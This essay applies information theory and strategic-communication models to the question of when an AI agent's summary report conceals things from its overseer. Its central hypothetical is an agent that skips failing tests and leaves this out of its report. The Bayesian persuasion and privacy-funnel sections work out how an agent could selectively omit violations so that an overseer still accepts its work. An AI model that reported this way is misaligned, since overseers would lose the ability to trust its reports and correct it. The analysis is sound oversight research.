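# When lossy summarization by AI systems becomes concealment

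## Why every report loses information

Lossy summarization shortens a text so that nobody can rebuild the original from the summary. AI agents (systems built on language models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and reading the results) do this when they report on a finished job. The overseer, who may be a person or a monitoring program, relies on the report to judge or correct the agent, but the report has to leave out nearly everything. We need an account of the loss that no report could avoid before we can say when omission stops being compression and becomes concealment. Information theory has had such an account since the 1950s.

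In a hypothetical case, a company has a coding agent move its billing service to a new database overnight. The agent works for six hours and leaves a 9,000-line record of commands, error messages, edits, and test results. In the morning, an engineer finds a 150-word report that lists the tables the agent moved and the files it changed, and correctly states how many tests pass. She uses the report to decide whether to put the change into service, send it back, or check the record. Over time, she also uses such reports to decide how much work to let the agent do unsupervised. The report doesn't mention that two tests failed and the agent marked them to be skipped, which appears in the record somewhere past line 6,000.

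At ten words a line, the record is about 90,000 words long, so the 150-word report has room for only one word in 600. Whatever the agent writes, many different sequences of events that night would have led to the same report, and the engineer cannot tell from it which one occurred.

### Counting what a report can carry

Information theorists treat a report as a choice from a list of possible reports. The encoder is the procedure that turns records into reports. If it can produce M different reports, each one narrows the possible records to one of M groups and carries at most log₂ M bits. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) defines the rate for a sequence of n symbols as (1/n) log₂ M, which is that maximum divided by the length of the original. In practice, the word limit sets the rate for an agent's report.

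Some shortening is free. A record that contains the same test output forty times can shrink a long way before anything is lost, and entropy measures how far. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits per flip. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads one time in ten has about 0.47, because most of its flips are tails and a reader could have guessed them. Entropy is the smallest average number of bits from which someone can still reconstruct the original exactly. Below it, something has to go, and six hours of debugging contain far more surprises than 150 words can hold.

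The mutual information between the original X and its reconstruction X̂, written I(X; X̂), measures how much information survives. It equals H(X) − H(X | X̂), the reader's uncertainty about X before reading minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. It ranges from zero, when the report would have read the same whatever had happened, to the full entropy H(X), when the report determines the original completely.

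To distinguish a trivial loss from a serious one, the theory also needs a distortion measure. *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* (Shannon, 1959) introduced it as a table of non-negative numbers, each giving the penalty if one letter of the message arrives as another. The simplest table, Hamming distortion, has a 0 for every correct letter and a 1 for every wrong one, so the average distortion is the share of letters the reader gets wrong.

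Shannon's rate-distortion function puts these pieces together:

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all encodings with E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D

R(D) is the fewest bits an encoding can convey about X while keeping the average distortion within D, the most the reader will tolerate. We minimize mutual information, even though a reader would like more of it, because every bit that X̂ holds about X has to pass through the encoder and adds to the length of the encoding. The limit on distortion separately keeps the result good enough. For long enough sequences, some code achieves distortion D at any rate above R(D), but no code, however complex, achieves it at a rate below R(D).

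### The fair coin

For a fair coin with Hamming distortion, the rate-distortion function is R(D) = 1 − h(D) for D between 0 and one half. *Elements of Information Theory* (Cover and Thomas, 1991) gives a short proof. After seeing the reconstruction X̂, the reader is unsure only whether it is wrong about the flip. If errors occur at a rate of at most D, that uncertainty is at most h(D) bits. The flip started with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the reconstruction must have supplied at least 1 − h(D) bits. A suitable random pattern of errors achieves this bound.

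If the reader may be wrong about one flip in four, then D = 0.25, h(0.25) is about 0.811, and R(0.25) is about 0.189. Less than a fifth of a bit per flip is enough, partly because guessing alone gets half the flips right.

The obvious way to reach the same accuracy uses far more bits. Krishnamachari keeps only the first flip in each pair, and the decoder repeats it, turning a 0 into 00 and a 1 into 11. Half the discarded flips come out wrong, which gives a distortion of 0.25 at a rate of 0.5 bits per flip, more than two and a half times the minimum rate for that distortion. No code for blocks of two flips does better at that rate, but long blocks could bring the errors down to about 11% at the same rate. The penalty for short blocks shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the block length, so a single short message will usually need more bits than R(D) even when its writer does everything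 right.

A biased coin is closer to the engineer's situation. If the coin lands heads one time in a hundred and the reader tolerates an error rate of 1%, then R(D) = 0. The shortest adequate report is no report at all, which is equivalent to always sending "all tails" and is wrong only when the coin lands heads. If heads represents a step where the agent did something it shouldn't have, an optimal encoder for minimising the share of misdescribed steps will omit every one of those events.

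Cover and Thomas derive a related result for a record of several independent Gaussian quantities with different variances, using squared error as the measure. The best description assigns no bits to any quantity whose variance falls below a threshold, and the threshold rises as the number of available bits shrinks. An efficient compressor will therefore ordinarily omit some subjects completely, so an omission can't by itself count as evidence of concealment.

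### No best summary without a distortion measure

All of these optima depend on how somebody chose to weight different errors. In an example from Cover and Thomas, shifting a speech waveform slightly in time produces a large squared error, yet a listener hears practically the same thing. An engineer who minimises squared error will therefore use bits to preserve a difference that no listener would notice.

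Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, apply rate-distortion theory to text. In the classical theory, the compressed message can be any string of bits, because a decoder expands it before anyone reads it. People read a summary directly, so Arda and Yener define both quantities between a text T and its summary S: the rate is the largest fraction of the text's length that the summary may take up, and the distortion d(S, T) measures how badly the summary matches the text. Their summarizer rate-distortion function is the minimum of I(S; T | ℓ(T)) / L̄ subject to an average distortion of at most D, where ℓ(T) is the length of the text and L̄ is the average length. They prove that, apart from a small correction when summary lengths vary, no summarizer can achieve distortion D at a rate below this minimum.

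Their illustration has four equally likely texts and four permitted summaries, with these costs:

| Summary | Text 0000 | Text 0001 | Text 0011 | Text 0111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 00 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With room for three symbols, a summarizer can always pick the summary with zero penalty. With room for two, the lowest average penalty is 0.25. With room for one, the summarizer does best by writing 0 for the text 0000 and 1 for the other three texts, which gives an average penalty of 0.75.

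A small variation, which is not from the paper, shows how much the best summary depends on the table. Let 0111 stand for the night on which the agent skipped the tests, and suppose the reader cares only about recognising that night. A one-symbol summary is then perfect if it uses 1 for 0111 and 0 for everything else. Scored by the original table, this policy averages 1.25, which is much worse than 0.75. The policy that was best under the original table gives 0111 the same symbol as two harmless nights, so a reader who receives a 1 has a one in three chance of being right if she sounds the alarm. The texts and the length limit are the same in both cases, but each policy is optimal for one reader and poor for the other.

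The choice of error measure shapes the optimal encoding beyond toy tables too. For the coin, Krishnamachari shows that an optimal encoding must render x as x̂ with probability proportional to Q(x̂) · 2^(−λ d(x, x̂)), where Q(x̂) is how often the encoding uses x̂ overall, d(x, x̂) is the measured size of the error, and λ grows as the tolerance for error tightens. Errors therefore become exponentially rarer as their measured size increases.

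For real text, someone has to choose a distortion measure that a computer can evaluate. Arda and Yener worked with CNN/DailyMail, a set of about 300,000 news articles. They could not estimate each text's probability by counting, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-word strings. Instead, they used a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings and defined distortion as the squared distance between the embeddings of a text and its summary. Then they ran three widely used summarization models at several lengths and compared the results with the computed curve. The curve was a plausible floor for all three models, but it was less accurate at low distortion because it rises to infinity at zero distortion, while returning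 the article unchanged achieves zero distortion at a rate of 1.

The curve measures how far a summary drifts from the general meaning of its source at a given length. Two of the models were trained on the same news collection and performed about equally well, while the third was trained on other data and did worse. Arda and Yener take this ordering to confirm that embedding distance is a reliable measure. This is weak evidence, because it comes from three models in an order most people would have guessed. It also doesn't show whether the measure registers small facts that matter a great deal. Two accounts of the billing migration that differ only in a clause about skipped tests would probably have nearly the same embedding, because they share nearly all their content.

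Other researchers measure distortion by what the reader does with the summary. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) study a pattern common in agent systems such as Claude Code and Deep Research, where one model (the compressor) condenses a long document and another (the predictor) answers a question from the condensed text alone. They define distortion as one minus the accuracy of the answers. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) measures distortion as the percentage of questions that a summary leaves unanswered, and plots it against the summary's length.

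Both choices fit the engineer's needs better than embedding distance does, but they make the difficulty one of choosing the right questions. A summary that omits the skipped tests scores perfectly if nobody thought to ask about them. He and colleagues also give their compressor the question in advance, and the engineer hasn't asked one. She could at least name a variable she cares about and accept the loss of information unrelated to it, which is the idea behind the information bottleneck.

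Compressors leave out information even when they are given the question. Of the errors that He and colleagues traced to the compressor, 30.4% were summaries that omitted details the answer required, 33.3% were summaries that contained no answer, and 36.3% were summaries that contained a wrong one. Longer summaries were not necessarily more informative. A compressor with 7 billion parameters produced summaries 4.6 times shorter than those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the answers based on them were 1.6 times as accurate. A missing fact may therefore mean only that the summarizer was not very good and used the available space poorly.

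### Summaries of summaries

Long-running agents often summarise in stages. One agent condenses the work of several others, or an agent replaces the older part of its own history with a short summary so that it can continue (developers call this compaction) and later writes its final report from what is left. The data processing inequality governs such chains. If a record X yields a summary Z, and someone writes a second summary W from Z alone, then

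I(X; W) ≤ I(X; Z)

Processing a report cannot increase the information it carries about its source, and each further lossy step can remove more. For example, a reconstruction of fair coin flips that is wrong a quarter of the time carries about 0.189 bits per flip. If that reconstruction is copied again with the same error rate, and the new errors are independent of the old ones, the result is wrong 37.5% of the time and carries about 0.046 bits per flip, so the second stage loses about three quarters of the information that survived the first.

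The inequality applies to any single fact as well as to the whole record. If the first summary would have read the same whether or not the agent skipped the tests, it contains no information about whether it did, and neither does anything written from that summary alone. A stronger model may produce a fuller and more confident account from the same summary, but whatever it adds about that night is a guess based on what such nights are usually like.

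He and colleagues report that, on a set of questions about synthetic patient records, enlarging the compressor from roughly 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by only 12%. We would expect this difference if the predictor cannot recover what the compressor dropped. The models are old and mostly small, so the exact percentages will not carry over to current ones.

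The inequality holds only when W depends on the record through Z alone. An overseer who can go back to the 9,000 lines is not limited by what the first summary left out, provided that someone kept the lines and she has a reason to look.

### Two proposed tests for concealment

The two skipped tests could be missing from the engineer's report for innocent reasons: the word limit, a measure that gives little weight to two tests in several hundred, or clumsiness. Two proposals address what would make the omission concealment.

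On one proposal, the report conceals if its 150 words are a good compression by the agent's distortion measure, which scores how bad each omission or error is, but a poor one by the engineer's. The agent has such a measure at least in the thin sense that its training penalised some outcomes, such as a low rating or a rejected change. These need not match the outcomes the engineer wants to avoid, which include a billing service that charges customers twice. A report can conceal in this sense even if every sentence in it is true.

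The other proposal is to check whether the agent tends to omit objectionable facts, meaning facts that would lead the overseer to correct, stop or distrust it. On this view, a report conceals when it is more likely to omit objectionable facts than harmless ones that take as many words to state and matter as much to the task. For the billing agent, one would compare the skipped tests with a harmless fact, such as a change in the order the tests run, and count how often each reaches the engineer over many nights.

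## Theory: when agent and overseer count losses differently

Suppose a report conceals when it is a good compression for the agent but a poor one for the overseer. We can measure how poor it is by avoidable loss, which is the overseer's expected loss under a given way of reporting minus the lowest expected loss that any way of reporting could achieve at the same length. We subtract that minimum because it comes from the length limit, and no summariser could have avoided it.

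### Two facts and one bit

A constructed example with two facts shows how this measure behaves. Each run of an agent ends in a result A, which is equally likely to be a success or a failure. Whatever the result, the run has a one in ten chance of including a rule violation B. The report holds one bit. The overseer loses 1 if she is wrong about A and w if she is wrong about B.

If the bit gives the result, she assumes there was no violation and is wrong in a tenth of runs, so her expected loss is 0.1w. If the bit instead tells her whether there was a violation, she has to guess the result, and her expected loss is 0.5. An encoder could also sort the four kinds of run into two groups in five other ways (by flagging only failed runs with a violation, for example), but none of these beats the better of the two simple reports at any value of w.

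At w = 3, the overseer's loss is 0.3 if the agent reports the result and 0.5 if it reports the violation. With only one bit available, she would also choose to hear the result, so omitting the violation causes no avoidable loss. At w = 10, omitting the violation gives her a loss of 1.0, while reporting it would have given her 0.5, so the avoidable loss is 0.5. The omission starts to cause avoidable loss once w exceeds 5, though the agent may write exactly the same report above and below that value.

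Avoidable loss describes a way of reporting over many runs, not a single report. A violation occurs in one run out of ten, and silence about it causes the full loss w in that run and no loss in the other nine.

It also depends heavily on the length limit. If the report can take three forms (about 1.58 bits) instead of two, the agent can write "success", "failure" or "violation", and the overseer has to guess the result only in runs with a violation. Her expected loss falls to 0.05. Measured against that, silence at w = 3 has an avoidable loss of 0.25. A clause about two skipped tests would take up perhaps eight of the 150 words in the engineer's report, so the length limit is a weak excuse there unless the report also had to fit many other facts.

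### Compressing by the wrong measure

Avoidable loss doesn't require a motive. Lapidoth (1997), in *On the role of mismatch in rate distortion theory*, asked how well a reader can do when the encoder picks the description closest to the source under one distortion measure, d₀, but the reader's errors count under another, d₁. The codebook, the list of permitted descriptions, can be designed to suit the reader within a rate limit. In the two-fact example, an encoder that puts a weight of 3 on errors about the violation, when the overseer's weight is 10, will always report the result, and the overseer's loss will include the extra 0.5.

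*Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (Scarlett, Guillén i Fàbregas and colleagues, 2020) gives ordinary engineering reasons for a mismatch. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a compressed image or recording good, so engineers use squared error as a stand-in. A designer may also build a system around one measure and later decide that another is better, or the hardware may be too imprecise to run the best encoder. *Mismatched Rate-Distortion Theory* (2022) likewise cites ignorance of the true measure and practical constraints.

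In an example that Scarlett and colleagues take from Lapidoth, the source produces pairs of fair bits. The reader weights errors in both bits equally, but the encoder can weight errors in the first bit at 0.2 and in the second at 0.8. If the report has room for one bit per pair, an encoder with the reader's weights would get 11% of the bits wrong over long sequences. By their formulas, the mismatched encoder using a random codebook gets about 2% of the second bits wrong but 28% of the first, for an average of about 15%.

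Giving each bit its own codebook eliminates this loss, because the encoder then picks the closest entry for each bit separately and the weights no longer affect its choice. The equivalent for an overseer would be a report form with a fixed space for each subject, so that the agent can't use the space for violations to say more about results. This works because the encoder still counts an error in the first bit as a loss, though a small one. But an agent that benefited when the overseer was wrong about violations would fill in that part of the form incorrectly.

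In another example, the source has three equally likely symbols. The encoder counts all errors equally, but the reader doesn't count errors about the third symbol. At a rate of a third of a bit per symbol, the reader's loss is about 0.22 per symbol with a codebook that uses the three symbols evenly, and about 0.07 with one that never uses the third. Removing the third symbol from the codebook cuts her loss by about two thirds because the encoder no longer uses bits on a distinction she doesn't need.

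### Who is bound in advance

When the agent has its own loss function, the outcome depends on whether the agent or the overseer must commit to a strategy first. In *Point-to-Point Strategic Communication*, Le Treust and Tomala (2020) solve four versions of this problem, in each of which an encoder and a decoder with different distortion functions communicate over a channel of limited capacity.

| Case | What happens | Reporting arrangement it resembles |
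|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Agent and overseer choose the code and its reading together | A developer builds the summariser around the overseer's stated costs |
| Sender commits first (Bayesian persuasion) | The agent fixes a reporting policy, and the overseer makes the best use of it that she can | A model with frozen weights, whose reporting habits the overseer has already measured |
| Receiver commits first (mismatched rate-distortion, mechanism design) | The overseer fixes how she will act on each report, and the agent then writes whatever suits it best | A published acceptance rule, or an automatic grader that doesn't change |
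| Neither commits (cheap talk) | Each does the best it can given what the other does | An agent and a reviewer who keep adapting to each other |

The last column is an interpretation, since Le Treust and Tomala write about abstract encoders and decoders. The second row fits least well. Frozen weights keep an agent's policy fixed, but the theoretical model also requires the overseer to know that policy, and few overseers have studied enough of an agent's reports to know it.

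The outcome can depend on who commits first. In the two-fact example at w = 10, suppose the agent loses 1 when the overseer is wrong about the result and 2 whenever she believes there was a violation. (Training can give an agent something like these losses.) If they cooperate, they can agree that the agent will report the violation, in which case she loses 0.5 and the agent loses 0.7. If the agent commits first, it will choose to report the result, in which case it loses nothing and she loses 1.0. If the overseer commits first to reading the bit as an answer about the violation, the agent will always answer no. She then has to guess both facts and loses 1.5, so in a single run she does better to accept a report of the result.

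Over many runs, a receiver can gain a good deal by committing in advance to how she will interpret messages. *Achievable Rates for Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender* (Vora and Kulkarni, 2023) describes a scheme in which the receiver takes a sequence of messages at face value only if its proportions match what the source normally produces. She reads any other sequence as an arbitrary one with the right proportions. Suppose an overseer knows that one run in ten involves a violation. She would take a hundred reports literally only if about ten of them admitted to one, so the agent could hide a violation only by inventing another elsewhere. The agent in the example loses 2 for each violation she believes in, real or invented, so the swap gains it nothing, and with even a slight preference for accuracy it would answer honestly.

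This doesn't work against every sender. Vora and Kulkarni prove that when the source has two symbols and the receiver wants to recover it exactly, the method works only if the sender's utility meets a certain condition. Otherwise, the probability of error tends to one whatever the receiver does. The method also relies on deliberate mistakes. A batch with thirty real violations would not get through, even though an overseer would most want to hear about that one. Because the receiver has to ignore some messages, the rate she can use is generally below the channel's capacity, even when the channel has no noise.

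*Single-Letter Characterization of the Mismatched Distortion-Rate Function* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2025) derives the lowest loss that a receiver who commits first can guarantee at each rate, a problem open since Lapidoth posed it. In the formula, the receiver chooses what she will do on each message and how often each message may occur. The encoder then picks the encoding that minimizes its own loss, with ties broken in the way that is worst for her. She never needs more than two regimes, one with a high rate and one with a low rate. An overseer with limited time to read might therefore do best by asking for long reports on some runs and short ones on the rest.

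If a report can be any length, the receiver can restrict herself to rules that give the encoder a reason to reveal everything. This result is called the revelation principle. Le Treust and Tomala point out that it fails when the rate is limited, because a complete report is no longer possible. Avoidable loss therefore compares a report with the best short report rather than a complete one.

Vora and Kulkarni don't regard Lapidoth's encoder as strategic in their sense, because its loss doesn't depend on what the receiver concludes. This distinction seems useful for AI systems too. A summariser trained to produce high-scoring text resembles Lapidoth's encoder. One that adjusts its text based on what the overseer will conclude is closer to Vora and Kulkarni's sender, and a better report form is less likely to correct its behaviour.

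### An agent that commits to its omissions

The agent in the two-fact example could succeed by staying silent because the overseer assumed that all was well. Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, is more interesting when she doesn't assume this. Suppose she loses 19 if she accepts a run with a violation and 1 if she rejects a clean run, so she accepts a run only if she puts the chance of a violation at 5% or less. One run in ten has a violation, so an agent that never mentions violations will have all its work rejected, while an agent that reports every violation will have 90% accepted.

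The agent can do better by committing to mention only about 53% of violations. Exactly 5% of the runs without a mention then contain a violation, which is just low enough for the overseer to accept them, and acceptance rises to about 95%. Knowing that an agent omits violations, and even how often, doesn't by itself protect an overseer. This overseer knows the policy and has the odds right, but her expected cost is 0.9, the same as if she received no reports and rejected every run. One bit per run would have been enough to tell her about every violation and reduce her cost to zero, so the avoidable loss is the full 0.9.

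Versions of the model with squared-error costs show more precisely which subjects an agent will leave out. *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (Munif, Varma and Lasaulce, 2026) considers a sender that observes a quantity m and commits to a policy. The receiver then forms her best estimate, u. A sender that wants u to equal m plus a constant will reveal everything. Because the receiver knows the policy, her estimates are right on average. The sender therefore cannot shift her average estimate, and withholding information only adds error.

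The result is very different if the sender wants u to track a scaled version of the truth, a·m. Its expected cost is then

(1 − 2a) E[u²] + a constant

and E[u²] increases as the receiver learns more. If a is above one half, the factor in front is negative and the sender reveals everything. If a is below one half, it reveals nothing. At exactly one half it is indifferent. The threshold depends on squared error, as Munif and colleagues note, and another measure of error would move it.

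An agent that reports on several quantities can reveal some completely and withhold others. Suppose it reports on two unrelated quantities, the amount of work it did and the seriousness of its violations. It wants the overseer to respond fully to the amount of work (a = 1), but to respond to the violations only 30% as strongly as she otherwise would (a = 0.3). Its best policy is to report the work completely and say nothing about the violations, even with no length limit.

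Akyol (2026), in *Semantic Rate Distortion and Posterior Design*, adds a limit on rate, so that one formula covers both compression and persuasion. The decoder estimates a state X. The encoder wants her estimate to match a "semantic" variable Θ = BX + V, where B is a linear transformation that reflects the encoder's own objectives and V is noise. When the quantities in X are unrelated and the encoder treats each one separately, each has an effective weight

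λ = w(2b − 1)σ²

where σ² is its variance, w is how much the encoder minds errors about it, and b is the scaling the encoder would like. The factor 2b − 1 brings back the threshold of one half. The encoder then assigns bits by the threshold rule that Cover and Thomas give for ordinary compression, with λ in place of the variance. A quantity whose weight is zero or negative never gets any.

Suppose two quantities both have w = 1 and σ² = 1, and the first has b = 1. If the second has b = 0.6, its weight is 0.2, and the encoder leaves it out until the rate reaches about 1.16 bits per observation. An encoder designed to estimate both accurately would split the bits evenly from the start. If the second has b = 0.4, its weight is −0.2, and the encoder leaves it out at any rate. At one bit per observation, the report looks the same in both cases. A reader could tell them apart only by allowing a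 higher rate, which is the idea behind the budget test.

Akyol warns that when some weights are negative, the encoder's distortion need not fall as the rate rises, because a sharper estimate of those quantities makes the encoder worse off. An encoder free to use fewer bits than the rate allows will presumably do so. He also considers an encoder that observes both X and V, and so knows how its preference differs from case to case. Under similar simplifying assumptions, this encoder always leaves one combination of state and preference without any bits for each quantity. All of these results are for Gaussian quantities and squared error, and applying them to written reports requires some analogy.

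### When neither side is bound

An agent that can't commit to a reporting rule loses some of its ability to inform the overseer, even when it wants to. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this in their 1982 model of cheap talk, which is communication through messages that carry no penalty to send and that the receiver can't verify. In a standard version, the state x is uniform between 0 and 1, the receiver wants her estimate to equal x, and the sender wants it to equal x plus a constant bias. Both have squared-error losses. Suppose x is the quality of an agent's work and the bias is 0.05, so the agent wants the overseer to rate every piece of work slightly too high.

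The agent can't credibly report exact scores. If the overseer believed them, the agent would add 0.05 to each, and she would learn to subtract it. The agent can credibly report a few broad categories, because moving up a whole category would overshoot what it wants. At the boundary between two categories, the agent must be indifferent between them, which makes each category wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2. Three categories of widths s, s + 0.2 and s + 0.4 fill the range from 0 to 1 when s is about 0.133, which puts the cut points at 0.133 and 0.467. Four categories would need a total width of more than 1.2, so the agent can credibly report at most three, however large the channel.

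The overseer takes each of the three messages to mean the midpoint of its category, about 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. We can check the lower cut point. An agent whose work is worth 0.133 would like a rating of 0.183, which is as far from 0.067 as from 0.3.

The overseer's mean squared error is 0.0159. An honest code with three messages would divide the range into equal thirds and reduce the error to 0.0093, so the avoidable loss at that length is about 0.0067. With no limit on message length, an honest agent could give the exact score, and the whole 0.0159 would be avoidable. The overseer may do even worse, because the model also has an equilibrium with two messages, where the error is 0.0233, and one in which she learns nothing, where it is 0.0833. Engineers usually attribute coarse messages to a limited rate or a noisy channel, as *Information-Theoretic Approach to Strategic Communication as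 a Hierarchical Game* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2017) observes, but here the coarseness comes entirely from the difference in objectives.

Vagueness doesn't benefit the agent on average either. The agent's expected loss is the overseer's error plus the square of the bias, or about 0.0184 with three messages. If the agent could commit to giving exact scores, its loss would be 0.0025. This agrees with Munif and colleagues' result for a sender that has a constant bias and commits first. An overseer who learns an agent's reporting policy and can hold the agent to it may therefore get full reports from an agent that would otherwise use only three vague grades.

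### Whether the loss serves the agent

Avoidable loss can't be the whole test for concealment, because an honest mistake can cause it too. A summariser might try to keep the overseer's losses low but believe that w is 3 when it is 10. It would then report the result and leave out the violation, causing the same avoidable loss of 0.5 as a self-interested agent.

The natural fix is to require that the overseer's loss also benefit the agent, so that the agent does better with the report it sends than with the report that is best for the overseer. In the two-fact example at w = 10, the self-interested agent has a loss of 0 when it reports the result and would have a loss of 0.7 if it reported the violation, so the overseer's loss benefits it. The honest summariser wanted to spare the overseer a loss of 0.5 and failed, so the overseer's loss doesn't benefit it.

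With this addition, the proposal gives sensible verdicts in most of the cases above, but it is less clear about cheap talk. The three vague grades exist only because of the agent's bias, yet they make the agent worse off on average and help it in only about 27% of runs. For example, an agent whose work is worth 0.7 would like a rating of 0.75, and the vague top grade gets it 0.733, which is better for it than the exact score. An agent whose work is worth 0.95 also gets 0.733. It would much rather the overseer knew the truth, but she has no reason to believe the agent if it tells her. It seems most reasonable to count the runs where vagueness helps the agent as concealment and the others as a failure of trust, but then two reports with the same wording, written under the same policy, can be classified differently.

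The proposal also does not cover intentions that happen to do no harm. At w = 3, an agent that would hide a violation no matter what sends the report that is best for the overseer. The report causes no avoidable loss, so under the proposal the agent has concealed nothing, but the overseer would probably still want to know that it would have sent the same report at w = 10.

The engineer may not know w very well herself. She might give skipped tests little weight until the billing service charges some customers twice, and much more weight afterwards. Last month's report would be a poor compression under her new weight, but an agent that used the old one may have had no way of knowing that. A fair test has to use the weights that the agent could have known when it wrote the report.

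Even with the right losses, an overseer can't tell from one report whether an omission was self-interested or honest. Any honest summariser that puts w below 5 leaves out the violation and produces the same text as the self-interested agent. The overseer can learn more by telling the summariser that w is 10, because an honest one should then start reporting violations, although a self-interested agent might also do so if it expected the overseer to check.

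Patterns over many reports help somewhat in telling honest errors from self-interested ones. Honest errors about w can go in either direction. A summariser that believes w is 10 when it is really 3 will report violations at the expense of results, with an avoidable loss of 0.2, whereas an interested agent should make very few errors of that kind. But a summariser that learned from reports that seldom mentioned violations might also err almost entirely by leaving violations out, even though it gains nothing from doing so.

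## Theory: compressing for relevance and compressing to hide

An engineer who can't assign a value to w can usually still name the subject she wants to learn about. In 2000, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek built a theory of compression around that choice of subject, called the information bottleneck. Other researchers later reversed the approach to design releases that keep a reader from learning about a chosen subject, which is closer to what a concealing agent would do.

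### The information bottleneck

Let X be the record, T the summary, and Y the relevant variable, meaning whatever the reader wants to know. The information bottleneck is the summary that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term counts the bits the summary carries about the record, and the second counts the bits it carries about Y. The summariser sees only the record, so by the data processing inequality I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;T).

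β is the largest number of bits the designer will add to the summary to gain one bit about Y. If β is 1 or less, an empty summary is best, because a bit about Y always takes up at least one bit of summary. Above 1, the best summary depends on how closely X and Y are related. *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) gives a formula for the case where both are Gaussian. Suppose X is a score on a test suite, Y is how well the service will run, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The full score carries about 0.74 bits about Y. The best summary stays empty until β passes 1.56. At β = 2 it uses 0.42 bits and conveys 0.24 bits about Y, and at β = 5 it uses 1.42 bits and conveys 0.58. Each further fraction of a bit about Y takes up more of the summary than the last, so only a designer with a high β will include it.

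In the two-fact example, the record determines both facts exactly, so β matters only in whether it is above 1. If it is, the best summary gives the whole of Y and nothing else. If the designer sets Y to the result, the summary reports the result and omits the violation however much room there is, because a bit about the violation adds length but no information about Y. If Y covers both facts, the summary reports both, which takes about 1.47 bits (1 for the result and 0.47 for the violation).

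The bottleneck does not include w, since it counts every bit about Y equally. Suppose Y covers both the result and the violation, but the report can take only two forms. Reporting the result conveys 1 bit and reporting the violation conveys 0.47, so the designer would choose to report the result even at w = 10, when the overseer would rather hear about the violation. Naming a relevant variable is easier than setting weights, but it gives no extra weight to a rare event that matters a great deal.

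### The privacy funnel

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, consider a person who shares data X with an analyst in return for some service. The data are correlated with something private, S, so the person releases an altered version T. The privacy funnel is the release that minimises

I(S;T), subject to I(X;T) ≥ r

where r is the least the person may disclose and still get the service.

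Makhdoumi and colleagues point out that the funnel is the opposite optimisation to the bottleneck. If we treat S as the bottleneck's relevant variable, the bottleneck makes I(S;T) large and I(X;T) small, and the funnel does the reverse.

The algorithms for the two problems both start from a complete release and repeatedly merge two messages into one vaguer message, but they choose the mergers differently. The funnel algorithm chooses the merger that hides the most about S while T still carries at least r bits about X. The bottleneck algorithm chooses the merger that saves the most length while T still carries enough about S.

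The two-fact example starts with four messages: a clean success, a success with a violation, a clean failure, and a failure with a violation. Let S be whether a violation occurred. With r set to 1 bit, the funnel algorithm can merge the two success messages and then the two failure messages, so the report gives only the result. If the bottleneck algorithm has to keep everything about S, it merges the two clean messages and then the two with a violation, so the report says only whether a violation occurred.

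Asoodeh and Calmon describe the two problems as the edges of one region. If we plot every possible summary by how much it reveals about X and how much it reveals about S, the bottleneck gives the upper edge of the region and the funnel gives the lower edge. In the two-fact example, a summary that reveals one bit about X can reveal anything from zero to the full 0.47 bits about the violation. Makhdoumi and colleagues estimated both edges for data from the 1994 US census, with age and income as the private variables and age, gender and education as the data to release. They warn that a carelessly designed release may fall anywhere between the edges. The same could be true of summaries by an agent that gave no thought to violations, so summaries that consistently fall on the lower edge need some explanation, though it may be an innocent one.

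Mutual information may seem a remote way to measure harm to an overseer, but Makhdoumi and colleagues prove a link. If no single error costs the reader more than L, then seeing T can lower her expected cost from errors about S by at most

2√2 · L · √I(S;T)

with the information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At w = 10, an overseer with no information about violations expects to lose 1.0. A report that leaks 0.0001 nats can save her at most 0.28 of that, and a report that leaks nothing saves her nothing.

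### Concealment as a funnel

We can read concealment as a privacy funnel in which S is the set of objectionable facts and the agent hides them from the overseer. The agent has to disclose at least r bits because an engineer would reject an empty report. This is an interpretation, since Makhdoumi and colleagues write about people protecting their own data and don't discuss AI agents.

The funnel model suits the interpretation well because the analyst, like an overseer, is both the intended reader and the party from whom the sender hides S. In many other models of secrecy, the sender hides information from a separate eavesdropper. The two cases usually differ morally, however, since a person may be entitled to keep her income from an analyst, but an agent is rarely entitled to keep its violations from the engineer responsible for it. The funnel also describes what reports reveal but not how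 they came about. Training could produce such reports in an agent that never represents the overseer's objections.

The funnel assumes that the reader knows how the sender chooses its messages, so leaving something out can also reveal information. If the billing agent wrote "no tests skipped" after every clean night and only then, an engineer who had noticed the pattern would learn of every violation from the missing line. To hide violations from her, the agent would have to omit the line on clean nights as well.

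### Perfect privacy

The strictest funnel has perfect privacy, I(S;T) = 0, which means each possible report is exactly as likely after a violation as after a clean run. In the two-fact example, reporting only the result achieves this because violations are equally common in successful and failed runs.

Perfect privacy requires more than omitting the violation. If violations occurred in 15% of failed runs and 5% of successful ones, reporting the result would leak about 0.02 bits about whether a violation occurred, so the agent would have to obscure the result too. Real records contain many other hints, such as a longer running time or an unexpected change to a test file.

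Even so, a summary can often say something useful with perfect privacy. According to Asoodeh and Calmon, an informative summary with zero leakage always exists when the record can take more values than S, but none exists when the record has only two possible values and is correlated with S. If S is whether the agent skipped any tests, it has only two values, so a six-hour record easily meets the first condition.

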